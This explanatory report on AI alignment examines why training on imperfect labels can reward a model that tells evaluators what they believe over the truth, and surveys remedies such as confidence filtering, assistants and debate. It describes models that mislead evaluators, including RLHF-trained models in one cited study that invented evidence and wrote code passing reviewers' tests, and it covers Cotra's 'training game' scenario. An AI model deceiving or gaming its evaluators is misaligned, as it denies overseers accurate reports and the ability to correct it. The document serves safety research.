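# Ways to narrow the reward gap between honest and dishonest answers in supervised training

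## Why an honest answer can score lower than a dishonest one

In supervised training, developers collect questions and label each one with the answer they want. The machine-learning model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a formula called the loss turns the probability it gave the label into a penalty. An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. In the other common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, people score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Because human scoring is slow and expensive, a second model trained to imitate people's scores usually scores the answers instead.

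The labeller is the person, group or automated grader that judges the model's answers. Labellers make mistakes, and the training process has no other source of truth to check them against. If the labeller believes something false and the model has better information, the true answer scores lower than the false one the labeller believes. Added up over a training run, these differences make up the honesty gap, which is the amount by which the best dishonest way of answering outscores the honest one. If the gap is large, training steadily pushes the model away from honesty without anybody intending it.

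### Two policies and one careless engineer

Suppose a model is trained to judge whether code is correct. Its labels come from a software engineer who reads the same code, runs a few quick tests and records a verdict. The engineer is good at the job but misses subtle bugs. For example, one function splits search results into pages of ten but drops the last result whenever the total is an exact multiple of ten. The engineer tries it on 7 results and on 23, sees nothing missing, and records "correct", even though the model has noticed the bug.

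In machine learning, a policy is a rule for acting across all situations, and two policies matter here. The honest policy reports what the model considers most likely true. The labeller simulator gives the answer it predicts the labeller will accept. When the code has a bug that the model detects but the labeller missed, the honest policy answers "incorrect" and receives a heavy penalty, while the simulator answers "correct" and receives almost none. The two policies give identical answers on code with a glaring bug or no bug, so most of the training data rewards them equally, and the rest rewards the simulator more.

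Here, a model "knows" about the paging bug if it has the information and uses it elsewhere. For instance, when a user asks for a test, it might write one that fails when there are exactly 40 results. A model can be a labeller simulator without scheming. It only needs a learned habit of approving tidy code that works on small inputs, and the information that the code is broken.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a more everyday example. A trainer asks what happens when you break a mirror, marks "seven years of bad luck" as wrong and "nothing" as right, and does the same with a question about stepping on cracks. The model stops repeating folklore, as intended, but the marks fit "say what is true" and "say what the questioner believes" equally well. They would also fit a model that dismisses every question as superstition. The data are neutral between truth and agreement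 here because the questioner is right about mirrors, but they are not neutral in the example of the engineer and the paging bug.

### Christiano's naive strategy

This form of the worry goes back to 2021 posts by Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. He imagined training one AI both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. If the AI bought a stock because it expected a merger, he wanted it to tell people about the merger when they asked. In what he called the naive training strategy, developers pick questions that people can answer reliably, collect the answers and train on them. The hope is that there is a fairly simple translation from the model's picture of the world into ordinary language, and that gradient descent finds it because it scores well on good data.

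He saw two dangers in particular. The first is that if the labels contain predictable errors, a policy that anticipates them gets a lower loss than an honest one. The second is that an AI working among people needs a model of people anyway. It can reuse that model to predict what a labeller would say, whereas honest reporting might need new machinery to turn the AI's own concepts into words. Label errors change the scores, but a ready-made model of people only changes which policy training is more likely to find, so training could favour the dishonest policy even when both score equally well.

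In *a problem and three ideas*, Christiano (2021) illustrated the contrast with a model that watches a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next. Both versions of the model contain the same picture of the world. The "intended" version translates a question into that picture and reads off the answer, so if it predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, it can say so. The "instrumental" version uses the picture to predict what the people who produce the training data would answer, so it won't report the blackmail if the blackmailer has fooled them. Part of Christiano's proposed fix was to keep only examples on which a simple labelling process and a more elaborate one gave the same answer. He thought the agreement had to be exact, because otherwise the instrumental version would score higher than the intended one wherever the simple labels were wrong.

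A reader objected that the line between a "real" answer and a human's answer is blurry. For example, "No one entered the data centre" can be a reasonable reply if the only visitor had permission to be there. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but argued that everybody can still tell it apart from imitating people, because everybody accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated. That seems right for this purpose. Code review has borderline cases too, as an engineer and a model might disagree over whether very slow code counts as "correct", but a missing search result is not one of them.

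The Alignment Research Center later called the two policies the direct translator and the human simulator, and offered prizes for training methods that would produce the translator. It called the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. According to its *ELK prize results*, the centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The write-up sorts the main families of proposals by their counterexamples. The centre had already considered most of the approaches.

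### Cotra's argument and the replies to it

Christiano was mainly concerned with how a model would behave on questions outside its training data. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, focused on the training score itself in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagined a company that trains a very capable model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks and only basic safety measures. When the evaluators are wrong and Alex knows better, she wrote, "being honest would predictably get less reward" than telling them what they think is true. In one example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex would score higher if it discovered heliocentrism but kept quiet about it, or at least broke the news gently. Less dramatic examples include seeming more hardworking than it is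 and putting effort into the parts of a task that evaluators can easily see. Cotra called the strategy that earns the most reward "playing the training game".

On her account, Alex still has an incentive to be dishonest when evaluators are more careful, because it gains by exploiting whatever they miss. Honesty can at best tie with dishonesty, and only if the training data contain no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty pays. Some people had suggested to her that honesty might be an especially natural strategy for training to find, even if it scored somewhat lower. She did not find their arguments compelling. Counting on a training process to be strong enough to produce such a powerful model, yet too weak to find the higher-scoring dishonest strategy, seemed brittle to her.

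Her scenario requires a model that understands its own training and the psychology of its evaluators, but the honesty gap can arise with much less understanding. A model can gain from answering dishonestly once it has noticed which bugs the engineer tends to let through, even if it has no idea who the engineer is or why the labels exist.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the size of the gap depends on how people assign reward, so a clever scheme might bring truthful answers close to the best possible score. The commenter began with an idealised case in which the human's beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the human gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred unrelated claims. A naive scheme, which scores each answer by the logarithm of the human's probability for it, gives the highest reward to a model that affirms all hundred, although the human expects about thirty of them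 to be false. The commenter proposed judging the answers together and penalising any easily described pattern that the human's beliefs make extremely unlikely. Under those beliefs, the probability that all hundred claims are true is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, so affirming them all would be penalised, while the true answers would look like an ordinary random draw and would not be.

The commenter admitted that real people are not calibrated like that. The practical suggestion was to train only on questions whose answers the evaluators are extremely confident about. The model would then get no training on topics where people are unsure, and might not learn about them at all. The commenter also doubted that truthfulness is an easy strategy for gradient descent to find. Questions in ordinary language involve fuzzy human concepts. To learn those concepts, a model must learn how people see the world,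 which it also needs to know to exploit their errors.

In a reply listed on the forum LessWrong under *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, Cotra agreed that the problem does not look obviously impossible, "at least to push on quantitatively". Besides easy questions, she listed giving AI assistants to the human, staging debates between AIs, developing and testing tools against human bias, and asking different versions of the AI the same question to check for consistency. She had claimed only that the gap is big when nobody tries such things. She expected these methods to shrink it but thought that some gap would probably remain. Combined with interpretability (methods for reading what goes on inside a model) or a certain type of regularisation, they might still get gradient descent to favour honesty overall.

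Cotra and a commenter who writes as Not Relevant disagreed about how often honesty lowers a model's reward. Not Relevant thought that a model which had already learned to do what people want would meet such cases only through operator error, cosmic rays and other very rare events. Cotra answered that plain human feedback continuously pushes a model to do slightly better by telling evaluators what they want to hear. Not Relevant found that "pretty convincing" but added that training might give a mostly well-behaved model a few manipulative habits instead of turning the whole model into a reward-seeker, since some research suggests that a model which is already accurate does not always move on to a better hypothesis.

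### The gap as a product

The formula below is a simplification made for this report to keep the sources of the gap separate. None of these writers proposed it.

honesty gap = number of questions × share of labels that are wrong × share of wrong labels that are predictable × cost per disagreement

A predictable error is a wrong label that the model recognises as wrong and could have predicted. The penalty comes from the usual loss in supervised training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is one bit if the model gave the label a 50% probability, and it rises by one bit each time that probability halves. Suppose an honest model is 99% sure that the paging function is broken, so it gives "correct" a probability of 1%. If the engineer labels the function "correct", the honest model's loss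 is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. A labeller simulator that predicted this label with 99% probability has a loss of about 0.01 bits.

Suppose the engineer labels 100,000 pieces of code and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 5,000 wrong labels. Suppose also that 40% of those errors are predictable because they follow from habits, such as never testing exact multiples of the page size. The two policies disagree on these 2,000 labels, and the simulator gains roughly 6.6 bits on each, or about 13,300 bits in total. The other 3,000 errors are slips that neither policy can predict, and the formula assigns both policies the same loss on them. This slightly understates the simulator's advantage. A simulator that had learned the overall rate of slips would lower its confidence on the remaining questions from 99% to about 97%, which would reduce its loss by about another 2,000 bits.

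The gap of 13,300 bits averages only 0.13 bits per question, but the total grows in proportion to the data. Ten times as many labels from the same engineer contain 20,000 predictable errors and produce a gap of about 133,000 bits, because errors from a blind spot do not cancel out. Any advantage the honest policy gets from inductive bias (the tendency of a training process to favor some policies over others that fit the data equally well) is a fixed number of bits, so the gap will exceed it given enough data.

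A better model also widens the gap, even if the engineer's work stays the same, because it can predict more of the engineer's mistakes and is more confident in its own answers. If the predictable share rises to 80% and the model's confidence to 99.9%, the penalty for honesty is about 10 bits on each of 4,000 disagreements, or 40,000 bits on the original dataset. These figures are made up, but both the predictable share and the model's confidence plausibly rise with capability. The same reasoning applies to RLHF, where the penalty is lost reward and isn't measured in bits.

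The practical techniques reduce different factors in this product. Training only on questions that the labellers are sure of lowers the share of wrong labels, but usually leaves fewer questions to train on. Giving labellers assistants or more time also lowers the share of wrong labels. Correcting labellers' biases lowers both that share and the share of errors that are predictable, because biases make errors predictable. Softer scoring lowers the penalty for each disagreement with a label.

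Other techniques leave all four factors unchanged and try to offset their effect. Comparing answers across copies of a model, or across related questions, can penalise a simulator whose answers are inconsistent. Regularisation adds a term to the training objective, or a limit on training, that favours some policies for reasons other than how well they fit the labels. Rewarding admissions separately lets a model admit that an answer was bad without losing the score it earned.

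### What experiments have found

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to exploit evaluators' mistakes during ordinary training, when nobody intends them to. In one task, similar to the code-review example, a model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a set of algorithmic coding challenges with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. In the other task, the model answered questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word-pieces), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice.

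For the code task, the team first watched how people check programs. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, so during training, the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' actual verdicts, compared with 0.49 for full correctness and 0.63 for another evaluator's verdicts. Passing two easy tests therefore predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than full correctness did, which directly illustrates the labeller simulator's advantage.

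For the reading task, the team used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on that kind of question, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. After training, 35 evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The outputs covered 250 questions per task and came from both before and after training. The evaluators did not know which were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

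| | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time. The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response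 to a trigger, but it did no better than chance on these models.

The study is limited evidence for the honesty gap. The models were small, at 7 billion parameters, and are now old. The evaluators had limited time and the code reward was deliberately lenient, so wrong labels were far more common than the 5% in the worked example. The study also used reinforcement learning, which gives a model more room to discover new ways of being persuasive than supervised training on fixed labels does. More importantly, the team compared outputs with the truth, not with what the model knew, so a model that wrote broken code without knowing it was broken would have produced the same results.

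A formal account from the same year defines deception without reference to the model's beliefs. In the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (AXRP, 2024), Emmons gave two conditions for calling an RLHF-trained policy deceptive. People must overestimate how well it did, and their estimate must be higher than it would be under the otherwise optimal policy. The rise in accepted wrong answers fits the first condition well. The second is harder to check because the experiment compared each trained model with its own earlier version, not with an optimal one.

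More recent work starts from the model's beliefs. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, assembled a suite of test cases in which models generate statements they believe to be false, and used it to compare ways of making models honest and of detecting lies. The best techniques they studied involved further training on generic anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty. By late 2025, then, research had turned to models that have the right answer and give a different one, which is the engineer's case. The suite does not measure how much reward honest answers lose in training. Measuring that would require knowing what a model believes about each piece of code, finding the labels that contradict those beliefs, and adding up the reward the honest answers lost.

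## Training only on questions the labellers are sure of

The most direct way to shrink the honesty gap is to leave out the questions that labellers are likely to get wrong. In the code-review example, the engineer might be reliable on short functions that sort or format data, but unreliable on code that handles time zones or many users at once. Developers could then train only on the sorting and formatting code. The easy set contains the questions whose answers labellers can judge reliably, and the hard set contains the rest, however difficult they are for the model. Developers hope for easy-to-hard generalisation, where a model trained only on labels from the easy set also gives good answers on the hard set.

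### How the selection works

Developers begin by asking labellers how sure they are of each verdict. An engineer checking code, for example, marks each function "correct" or "incorrect" and adds a probability, such as 80% or 99%, that the verdict is right. A second engineer labels the same functions without seeing those verdicts, and the developers record where the two agree. If the labeller is a model, developers can instead ask it each question several times and measure how often it gives the same answer. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a language model answer each maths question ten times and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence.

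These confidence figures mean little until someone checks them, so developers set aside a random sample of the labelled functions and use slower methods to find out which verdicts were right. They might run the code for a year and collect bug reports, or pay for a long audit. If 5% of the verdicts the engineer marked "99% sure" are wrong, developers can treat that mark as meaning 95%.

Experiments with small models as labellers show that unchecked confidence can be a poor guide to which answers to keep. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained models on answers from smaller ones and compared rules for selecting those answers. On chess puzzles labelled by a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence gave worse results than keeping random answers for four of the five models trained on them. On multiple-choice questions,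 keeping only answers on which two small models agreed was worse than random selection for the three largest Qwen models. Both rules did worse than selection by a small network that had learned, from questions with known answers, to estimate from the labeller's internal activity whether its answer was right. Developers can't examine an engineer's internal activity this way, so they depend more heavily on the checked sample.

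The last step is to set a threshold and discard every label below it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a way to choose one. For each candidate threshold, they take the checked labels that score above it, count the wrong ones, and add a safety margin for the size of the sample:

upper limit on the share of wrong labels = share wrong in the sample + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of checked labels above the threshold, and δ is the chance of being wrong that the developers will tolerate. They then pick the threshold that keeps the most labels while its upper limit meets their target. With a target of at most 10% wrong labels, this rule kept 16.1% of the labels, and the error rate among them stayed below 10%. The guarantee holds strictly only for a single threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds on one sample weakens it.

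The safety margin becomes a serious problem at low error rates. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of the kept labels are wrong, developers using this formula would have to check about 375,000 labels, even if they found no errors. With a formula designed for rare events, they would have to check only about 1,500, again finding no errors. But if the true error rate were exactly 0.2%, a sample of that size would have no errors only 5% of the time, so in practice the true rate has to be well below 0.2% before developers can show that the labels meet the target.

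### Fewer questions, fewer errors

The table extends the earlier calculation, at about 6.6 bits per predictable error, to two stricter thresholds. The figures are again invented.

| Labels kept | Wrong labels | Predictable share | Predictable errors | Honesty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 40% | 2,000 | 13,300 bits |
| Surest 60,000 | 600 (1%) | 40% | 240 | 1,600 bits |
| Surest 30,000 | 60 (0.2%) | 40% | 24 | 160 bits |
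| Surest 30,000 | 60 (0.2%) | 90% | 54 | 360 bits |

Keeping 30,000 labels at random would reduce the gap to about 4,000 bits, because there would be less data. Keeping the 30,000 labels that the labellers are most sure of reduces it to 160 bits, because those labels also have a lower error rate. Loosening the threshold to keep 60,000 labels makes the gap ten times larger.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the inductive bias. Suppose the training process favours the honest policy by 1,000 bits. Training then produces the honest policy with 30,000 labels but the dishonest one with 60,000. Developers don't know whether the real figure is 1,000 bits or 10, or whether the bias favours honesty at all. Collecting more data also still widens the gap, though much more slowly.

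Keeping only the 30,000 labels that labellers are surest of cuts the gap per label from 0.13 bits to about 0.005 bits, or to 0.012 bits if 90% of the errors are predictable. It would take roughly 2.5 million labels of this quality, or 1.1 million in the 90% case, to bring the total gap back to 13,300 bits.

### Why the surviving errors are predictable

The 90% row is the more realistic one, because selection removes slips much more easily than misconceptions. Suppose 2,000 of the engineer's 5,000 wrong labels come from misconceptions that every engineer at the firm shares, and the other 3,000 are slips. Developers bring in a second, equally good engineer and keep only the functions on which the two agree. Only about 90 of the slips survive, because the two engineers rarely slip on the same function, but all 2,000 shared errors survive because both engineers make them.

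The error rate has fallen from 5% to 2.2%, but the honesty gap is still 13,300 bits because the second engineer caught only errors that neither policy could have predicted. The predictable share of errors has therefore risen from 40% to 96%.

Stated confidence has the same weakness. Suppose a function gives February 2100 a 29th day, which is wrong because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Everyone at the firm believes that every fourth year is a leap year. The engineer tests the function on 2024 and 2028, sees the right dates and records "correct" with 99% confidence, as any colleague would.

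A capable model's training data probably includes the full rule, and it also includes a great deal of code and conversation by people who forgot it. The model can therefore predict both the right answer and the answer the engineer will give. A slip is much harder to predict because it depends on something like a phone ringing at the wrong moment, which can't be inferred from the function. Beliefs that many people hold confidently appear often in training data, so the model predicts confident errors best.

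Uzunoğlu and colleagues similarly argue that the usual confidence measures often give high scores to confident errors and low scores to answers that are correct but uncertain. Their own filter did better, but it was also less reliable on difficult material. About 2% of the labels it kept on general-knowledge questions were wrong, compared with 31% on a set of hard competition maths problems.

Comparing answers with the truth can catch a shared misconception, but only if the checkers don't share it too. The engineer's colleagues would approve the leap-year function in an audit because they have the same misconception, and nobody would notice the bug until 2100.

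### Does training on easy questions help with hard ones?

Discarding 70,000 labels is tolerable only if the model can still answer the kinds of question that went with them. Two studies from 2024 argued that it can. One, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), used six human measures of difficulty, which were school grade, expert rating, type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. It also used a seventh measure, based on how badly weaker models predicted the answer. In one dataset, high-school science and maths questions counted as easy and college questions as hard.

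The team mostly used Llama-2 70b, a model with 70 billion parameters, and repeated the tests on others with as few as 7 billion. The training was light. Some models only saw eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, while others trained on 160 questions. The team then tested every model on hard questions and calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data had provided:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

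The share recovered is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from training on easy data, divided by the gain from training on hard data. If accuracy were 50% without training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, the share recovered would be 80%. Across the human measures of difficulty, Hase and colleagues usually found between 70% and 100%. The share was lower when the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions was larger. With eighth-grade questions as the examples in the prompt, the share recovered on college questions was 74%, compared with 57% for third-grade questions.

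Another experiment tested whether it is better to train on easy questions when hard ones have worse labels. Hard labels were assumed to be wrong twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data gave better results on hard questions once the error rates reached about 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones. The errors came from an assumed rate rather than from people's misconceptions, so the test provides little evidence about predictable errors.

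In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and used two sizes of Llemma, a mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. They chose not to report a share of the gap recovered because models trained on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on all the problems, which makes training on hard data a poor upper limit.

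The paper's main idea was that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so a grader trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% on 500 test problems after supervised training on easy data. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of every level, using the grader trained on easy problems to reward its solutions. Its score rose to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on all levels.

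The gain came mostly on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard ones it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%. The grader helped more clearly in programming, on the same APPS problems that Wen and colleagues later used. A 34-billion-parameter model trained only on introductory problems fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems, and 10.7% when a grader trained on easy problems picked the best of 16 attempts.

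### Later corrections

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argued that the earlier studies had probably overestimated how far training carries across difficulty levels. They measured difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and chooses the values that best explain who got what right:

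probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

For each of six datasets, the team used results from more than 4,000 models to sort the questions into ten bins, from easiest to hardest. They then trained a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. The model improved most on neighbouring bins and less on more distant ones. On bins far from the one it was trained on, it sometimes did worse than it had before the training.

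Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of a question's difficulty mostly do not predict well how difficult it is for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. Most were weak, and some were negative. A set of questions that looks easy to people can therefore contain many that are hard for models.

This is partly encouraging for selecting questions by labeller confidence, because removing questions that people find hard does not necessarily remove those that models find hard. It might also explain why the 2024 results looked so strong. The warning applies more directly when the labeller is another model, because its confident answers are likely to be on questions that models find easy. The filter in *Trust Functions*, for example, favoured lower-rated chess puzzles. The ten-bin experiments are also limited by their small bins, which held only about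 75 to 1,200 questions each.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. The model scored 29.0% on level 4 problems after training only on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels. Training on a random subset of the same size gave worse results than training on the full set, so shorter training does not explain the benefit. Small models seem to gain little from problems that are much too hard for them.

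*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports experiments on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than students trained on a mixture.

Training may transfer less well to questions in a different form than to harder questions in the same form. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problems helped with larger ones in the same format under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which is the method closest to the engineer's case. When the same procedure appeared in a different format, the benefit was almost zero or negative. For code review, this suggests that labels on short sorting functions may help with long sorting functions, but much less with code that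 handles time zones.

### Why accuracy does not show honesty

All of these studies marked the hard questions against an answer key, so somebody already knew the answers. A labeller simulator that predicts what the key's author would write gets the same score as an honest model. Their scores would differ only if the key were wrong and the honest model answered correctly, and then the honest model would be marked wrong.

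The results are evidence against the models having learned to simulate somebody with a third-grade knowledge of science, because such a model would do badly on college questions, and the models in these studies got better at them. The results don't rule out a model that imitates a college examiner.

The training sets were also too small to put much pressure on honesty. Even if 5% of the labels in a set of 160 were wrong, and 40% of those errors were predictable, there would be only about three predictable errors and a reward gap of around 21 bits. Hase and colleagues thought that such light training draws out knowledge a model already has, perhaps by leading it to use an internal representation of truth. That would be a good sign for honesty, but their experiments could not distinguish it from the model predicting the answer key. They also warned that their results might not extend to unsolved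 scientific questions, and that the models might have memorised some test questions.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. Developers can train a model on a task that is easy to supervise and hope that good performance carries over to one that is hard to supervise, but results on the easy task only show how the model behaves on that task. To confirm that performance carries over, developers need a way to evaluate the hard task, which they lacked to begin with. Current models write well, but this is weak evidence that performance carries over, because people can judge writing and developers can train on it directly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used tests designed to be less forgiving and found that no easy-to-hard method performed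 reliably well.

### What the discarded questions cost

Selection leaves out disputed topics, which are often the ones people most want help with. It also changes the mix of subjects in ways developers may not notice. When Shi and colleagues raised their confidence threshold on maths problems, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. As the threshold rose, models trained on the filtered data improved at first and then got worse.

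Their remedy was to train a model on the confident labels, have it answer the discarded questions, and add the answers it gave most consistently to the training set. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on MATH from 34.0% to 35.2%. This method is riskier for honesty than for accuracy. If the model has become a labeller simulator by then, it will give the discarded questions whatever answers it expects people to accept, and may do so very consistently.

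Another approach collects weaker labels that people can still give reliably. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), each specialist judges only the answer option that belongs to their own field. A cardiologist might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Each label only rules out one option, so developers need more of them, but they can still use some questions that no single person can answer.

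*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a score that estimates whether the stronger model, rather than the labeller, can answer a question correctly. If the score is above a threshold, training uses the model's own answer. Otherwise, it uses the weaker labeller's verdict. Predictable errors can occur only where the model has knowledge the labeller lacks, so a perfect score would let the method remove all of them, including the leap-year mistake. The drawback is that nobody checks the model's answers to questions that score above the threshold.

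The model may also learn little from the questions that remain. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) examines training on questions that a model already answers correctly, where marking answers right or wrong provides almost no signal. As models improve, more of the questions that labellers are sure of will fall into this category.

The model may also learn to be honest only about easy questions. For example, a policy could tell the truth about short sorting functions but approve any tidy code that the engineer would struggle to check. It would score exactly as well as the honest policy on the 30,000 kept labels, because the developers have thrown away every question on which the two differ. A capable model could probably distinguish the questions people can check, since its input contains the same clues that make the engineer hesitate. Flawless labels on the kept questions would not fix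 this problem, and an impossibility theorem states this limit formally.

Developers could return some of the hard questions to the training set after taking the time to establish the answers. If the conditional policy is 99% sure that the engineer would approve a piece of broken code, and the corrected label says "incorrect", the policy loses about 6.6 bits. Over 150 such questions it would lose roughly 1,000 bits, more than the whole remaining gap in the table. However, a model could learn to be honest about anything that people might discover within a year, and still tell them what they want to hear about February 2100. Another option is to keep disputed questions but penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative.

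## Helping labellers make fewer mistakes

Developers can help labellers judge the hard questions rather than discard them. Cotra's list of ways to shrink the gap includes three kinds of help meant to lower the share of wrong labels: AI assistants, debates between AIs, and tools to counter human bias.

AI assistants might also help fix errors that a second engineer would miss, such as the leap-year mistake, which an assistant that has learned the full rule can point out. Whenever an error is predictable, a copy of the model in training has the information needed to correct the label. The difficulty is getting the copy to produce that information and getting the labeller to believe it.

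### Assistants that point out flaws

In the simplest arrangement, the engineer sees the code with a short critique. For the paging function, the critique might be "with 20 results, only 19 appear". The engineer tries 20 results, sees that one is missing and records "incorrect". Developers can reward the assistant for each flaw the engineer confirms and penalise it for false alarms. The share of wrong labels should fall because checking a specific claim about a bug is much easier than finding the bug.

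*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic's comments help weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. The judge saw either the stronger model's answer and its defence of that answer, or the same material plus comments from a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Letting the stronger model and the critic reply to each other brought almost no improvement over the critic's first comment alone.

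In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less themselves once they had a critic's comments to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that developers could test whether a critic is more accurate than the judge before paying for critiques.

People also tend to rely on an assistant too much. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and showed different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. Groups that also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts did better when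 the fact-checker was right but worse when it was wrong, so overall they did not do significantly better than people working alone.

The evidence also stopped helping in a later round, when the people were more experienced. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and a confidence score, made them less accurate than people working alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but did not significantly raise it when the AI was wrong.

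How much this over-reliance widens the honesty gap depends on which model assists the labeller. If the assistant and the model in training share a mistaken belief, an honest model gives the same wrong answer as the labeller and loses no reward. But if the assistant is an older, weaker model, the model in training may know better, and every mistake the labeller copies from the assistant becomes a predictable error.

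In an early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or the people alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggested that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This strategy raises the score without anyone catching the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

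Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own with GPT-4 and found no overall benefit from the simple kinds of help they tried, although reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident even in the incorrect ones.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate, the engineer reads an exchange between two models, one arguing that the function is correct and the other that it is broken. Each model is rewarded if the engineer picks its side. If false claims are harder to defend than to refute, the model arguing for the truth should usually win, and the engineer's label should be right more often.

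*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the best-known early evidence that debate helps judges. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, while the debaters could read the stories and quote passages that a tool verified. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the single adviser was.

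This is a much easier case than code review, because the judges mainly lacked a text that the debaters could quote. The engineer already has all the code and just hasn't noticed that something is wrong with it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic questions where nothing was hidden from the judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine, but on the tasks without a hidden text, it gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

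Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. The team ran the same test on AI judges, which were not given any beliefs in the runs shown here.

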